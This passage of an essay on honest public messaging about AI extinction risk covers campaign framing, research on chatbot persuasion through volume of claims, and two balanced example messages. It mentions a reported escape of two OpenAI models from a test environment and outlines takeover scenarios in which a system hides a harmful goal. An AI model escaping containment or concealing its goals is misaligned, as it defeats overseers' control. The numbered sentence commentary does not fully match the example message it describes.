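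Politicians have sometimes responded to plain warnings too. The campaign group ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024. By May 2026 it reported 125 signatories to a statement that names extinction as a risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, who had opposed slowing AI down, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". These examples don't show that frankness caused the politicians' responses. Fortune (2026) counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements about safety since 2023. One of these, a letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees, followed the reported escape of two OpenAI models from an isolated test environment.

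Each side could be right about a different audience. A short briefing may be enough to persuade a legislator to sign a statement, while a mass campaign needs people who will keep turning up. The Effective Altruism Forum post praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians and objects only to leading with extinction in public campaigns. MIRI also wants to reach the public, but it concentrates on policymakers and their advisers and doesn't invest in protests or grass-roots campaigning.

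### When the opening topic misleads

A speaker who cares about several dangers can honestly begin with jobs if that is the one the audience knows best, just as a physics course can start with falling apples. The choice becomes misleading when it gives people a false idea of why the speaker is there or what they are supporting.

Suppose a campaigner tells parents about children who became dependent on chatbots, then asks them to sign a petition to slow the development of all advanced AI. The campaigner's main reason is the risk of extinction, which nobody has mentioned. Parents who would have signed anyway have lost little, but some would have refused if they had known. The commenter under the forum post, for example, considers extinction risk "massively overblown" and won't join a movement devoted only to preventing it, but would gladly join one about harms that are visible now. A campaigner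 who recruits that person without mentioning extinction gets support that the person might otherwise have refused.

The post presents such differences as no obstacle, and says of the data-centre protesters, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." That is true, and people with different reasons can honestly support the same rule if they know what it does and what the organisation asking for it mainly wants. Leaving out that main aim is more serious if the campaigner accepts the argument, summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), that the possibility of extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". Promising to explain the aim later is not enough if people sign before they hear the explanation.

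The opening topic can also mislead people about how common a harm is. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm because people judge how often something happens by how easily they can remember an example (the availability heuristic). They give the case of a teenager who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. They acknowledge that it may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are, but consider such stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". By Noggle's test, a campaigner who tells such a story to make people overestimate the danger is manipulating them, even if every detail is true. Adding the best available figure for how often the harm happens would remove most of the problem.

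A speaker should also avoid treating present harms as proof of the larger danger. If a company replaces its translators with AI, that shows AI can do their work, but it is little evidence that AI will escape human control. An honest transition might be, "Job losses worry me, but something else worries me more, for different reasons."

Starting with extinction can mislead people as well. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that cigarette companies in the last century defended themselves by sowing doubt about the dangers of smoking, whereas AI companies do so by flooding the public with possible future risks. An executive who raised extinction mainly to distract people from a product's present faults would be trying to mislead them, just like the campaigner who hides the risk of extinction from parents. That would be dishonest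 even if it didn't work, and Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that such talk distracts people.

A plainly stated message can still be unbalanced. MIRI believes that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. It is honest in saying so, and it is open about trying to persuade people. But newcomers also need other sources, because from MIRI's message alone they would not learn that most experts give much lower probabilities.

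Suspicion can also build up over many campaigns. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public* complains that campaigners tested which messages would raise alarm, found that messages about extinction did not, and are now moving on to warfare and the environment. Campaigners can reasonably test whether people understand a message. But if they choose their arguments by popularity, sceptics can fairly ask whether the campaigners believe them.

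Some people in the industry would prefer less alarm. In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, Angelo (2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while some of them were facing personal attacks. The danger of violence is a good reason to avoid demonising people and to suggest lawful ways to act, but it doesn't justify giving a lower estimate of the risk than one believes.

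### When a chatbot explains the risk first

Many newcomers will probably ask a chatbot whether AI could kill everyone. Simon argues that persuasive chatbots will have less influence than people fear, because getting someone's attention is harder than changing their mind in an experiment. That limit matters less here, since a person who asks the question is already paying attention.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, chatbots competed with people to change participants' opinions on ten British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for these issues and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, the chatbots changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The chatbots' lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

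The chatbots' advantage seems to have come from saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, the chatbots made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

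The researchers had told these chatbots to persuade, so an ordinary answer about AI risk may not have the same effect. But the results do show that a chatbot could favour one side without any obvious bias in tone. For example, it could give 25 reasons to worry and 12 not to, then end by saying that experts disagree. A newcomer may remember the balanced ending, but has still read about twice as many claims for one side.

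To present the risk fairly, a chatbot would need to give each side a similar number of claims of similar strength, and few enough for the reader to check. This could still create false balance, so the chatbot should correct a factual error on one side without inventing one on the other to match. Its developer could randomise which side comes first and test the answers on informed people from both sides. Druckman's participants tended to stick to one side when they chose their own articles, so the chatbot could also offer the opposing argument when someone keeps asking about only one.

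The chatbot should also disclose that an AI company built it and has a financial interest in the answer. Disclosure isn't enough, because according to the same paper, labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. The company also decides which arguments its chatbot will make. Outsiders would therefore need to test the answers, for example by checking whether users can afterwards describe each position in words its supporters would accept.

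### Two first messages

The following message takes 150 words to introduce the case for worry to a newcomer.

> I think advanced AI is likely enough to cause human extinction or permanently end human control that governments should slow its development. Companies are building systems that pursue goals, and nobody can yet guarantee that a system far more capable than us would have goals we can live with. If it didn't, we might be unable to stop it. Nobody can measure the risk, and experts disagree. In 2022, skilled forecasters typically put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. In 2023, AI researchers typically put extinction or a similar loss of power at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The strongest objection is that today's systems learn about human values from our writing, and developers can correct faults as they appear. But I think a system could know our values and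 not act on them, and some faults may stay hidden until it's too late to correct them. I suggest reading the opposing message too.

Each of its nine sentences has a purpose:

1. The speaker discloses both the claim and the policy they want. "Likely enough" to justify that policy is more precise than "could happen", which most sceptics would accept.
2. The main argument gives readers a reason they can examine, without relying on the speaker's authority.
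3. This explains why unsuitable goals would be so dangerous in a very capable system.
4. Readers learn how weak the evidence is before they see any figures.
5. The forecasters' low figure shows that some well-qualified people think the risk is small.
6. The researchers' higher figures come with their own date and definition, because they answered a different question.
7. The objection is one that informed sceptics actually make.
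8. "My reply is" makes it clear that the answer is the speaker's opinion and doesn't settle the matter.
9. Readers who stopped here would have heard the objection only from someone who rejects it.

A sceptic could follow the same rules.

> I think governments should not slow the development of advanced AI, because it is too unlikely to cause human extinction or permanently end human control. A catastrophe would require a system to have a harmful goal, escape notice, and defeat people using other powerful AI systems to stop it. Each step may fail, and greater ability doesn't guarantee control. Nobody can measure the risk, and experts disagree. In 2022, skilled forecasters typically put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. In 2023, AI researchers typically put extinction or a similar loss of power at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The strongest objection is that a system far more capable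 than us could hide a harmful goal until we had lost control. But I think less capable systems would probably show the same fault first, giving developers time to find and correct its cause. I suggest reading the opposing message too.

This message is also 150 words long, and its sentences have the same purposes in the same order. The three sentences about the evidence are identical, so neither speaker can pick the more convenient figures. Both surveys are now several years old, so the speakers should replace the figures when comparable new ones appear.

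Neither message mentions the OpenAI models that escaped from their test environment. The worried speaker could call the escape a warning, and the sceptic could call it the kind of early fault that gives developers time to react. One sentence is too short to explain both readings, and describing such a vivid incident with only one reading would unfairly favour the speaker who holds it.

Each message is still an attempt to persuade, and each speaker ends by answering the other's objection. Teachers or websites trying to inform people should show both messages, in random order. They should also explain what harm slowing AI might do, such as delaying new medicines, because both speakers take a position on that policy without discussing its downsides. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studied how to communicate risk, notes that this is especially difficult for public policies, which can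 affect groups differently and over several generations.
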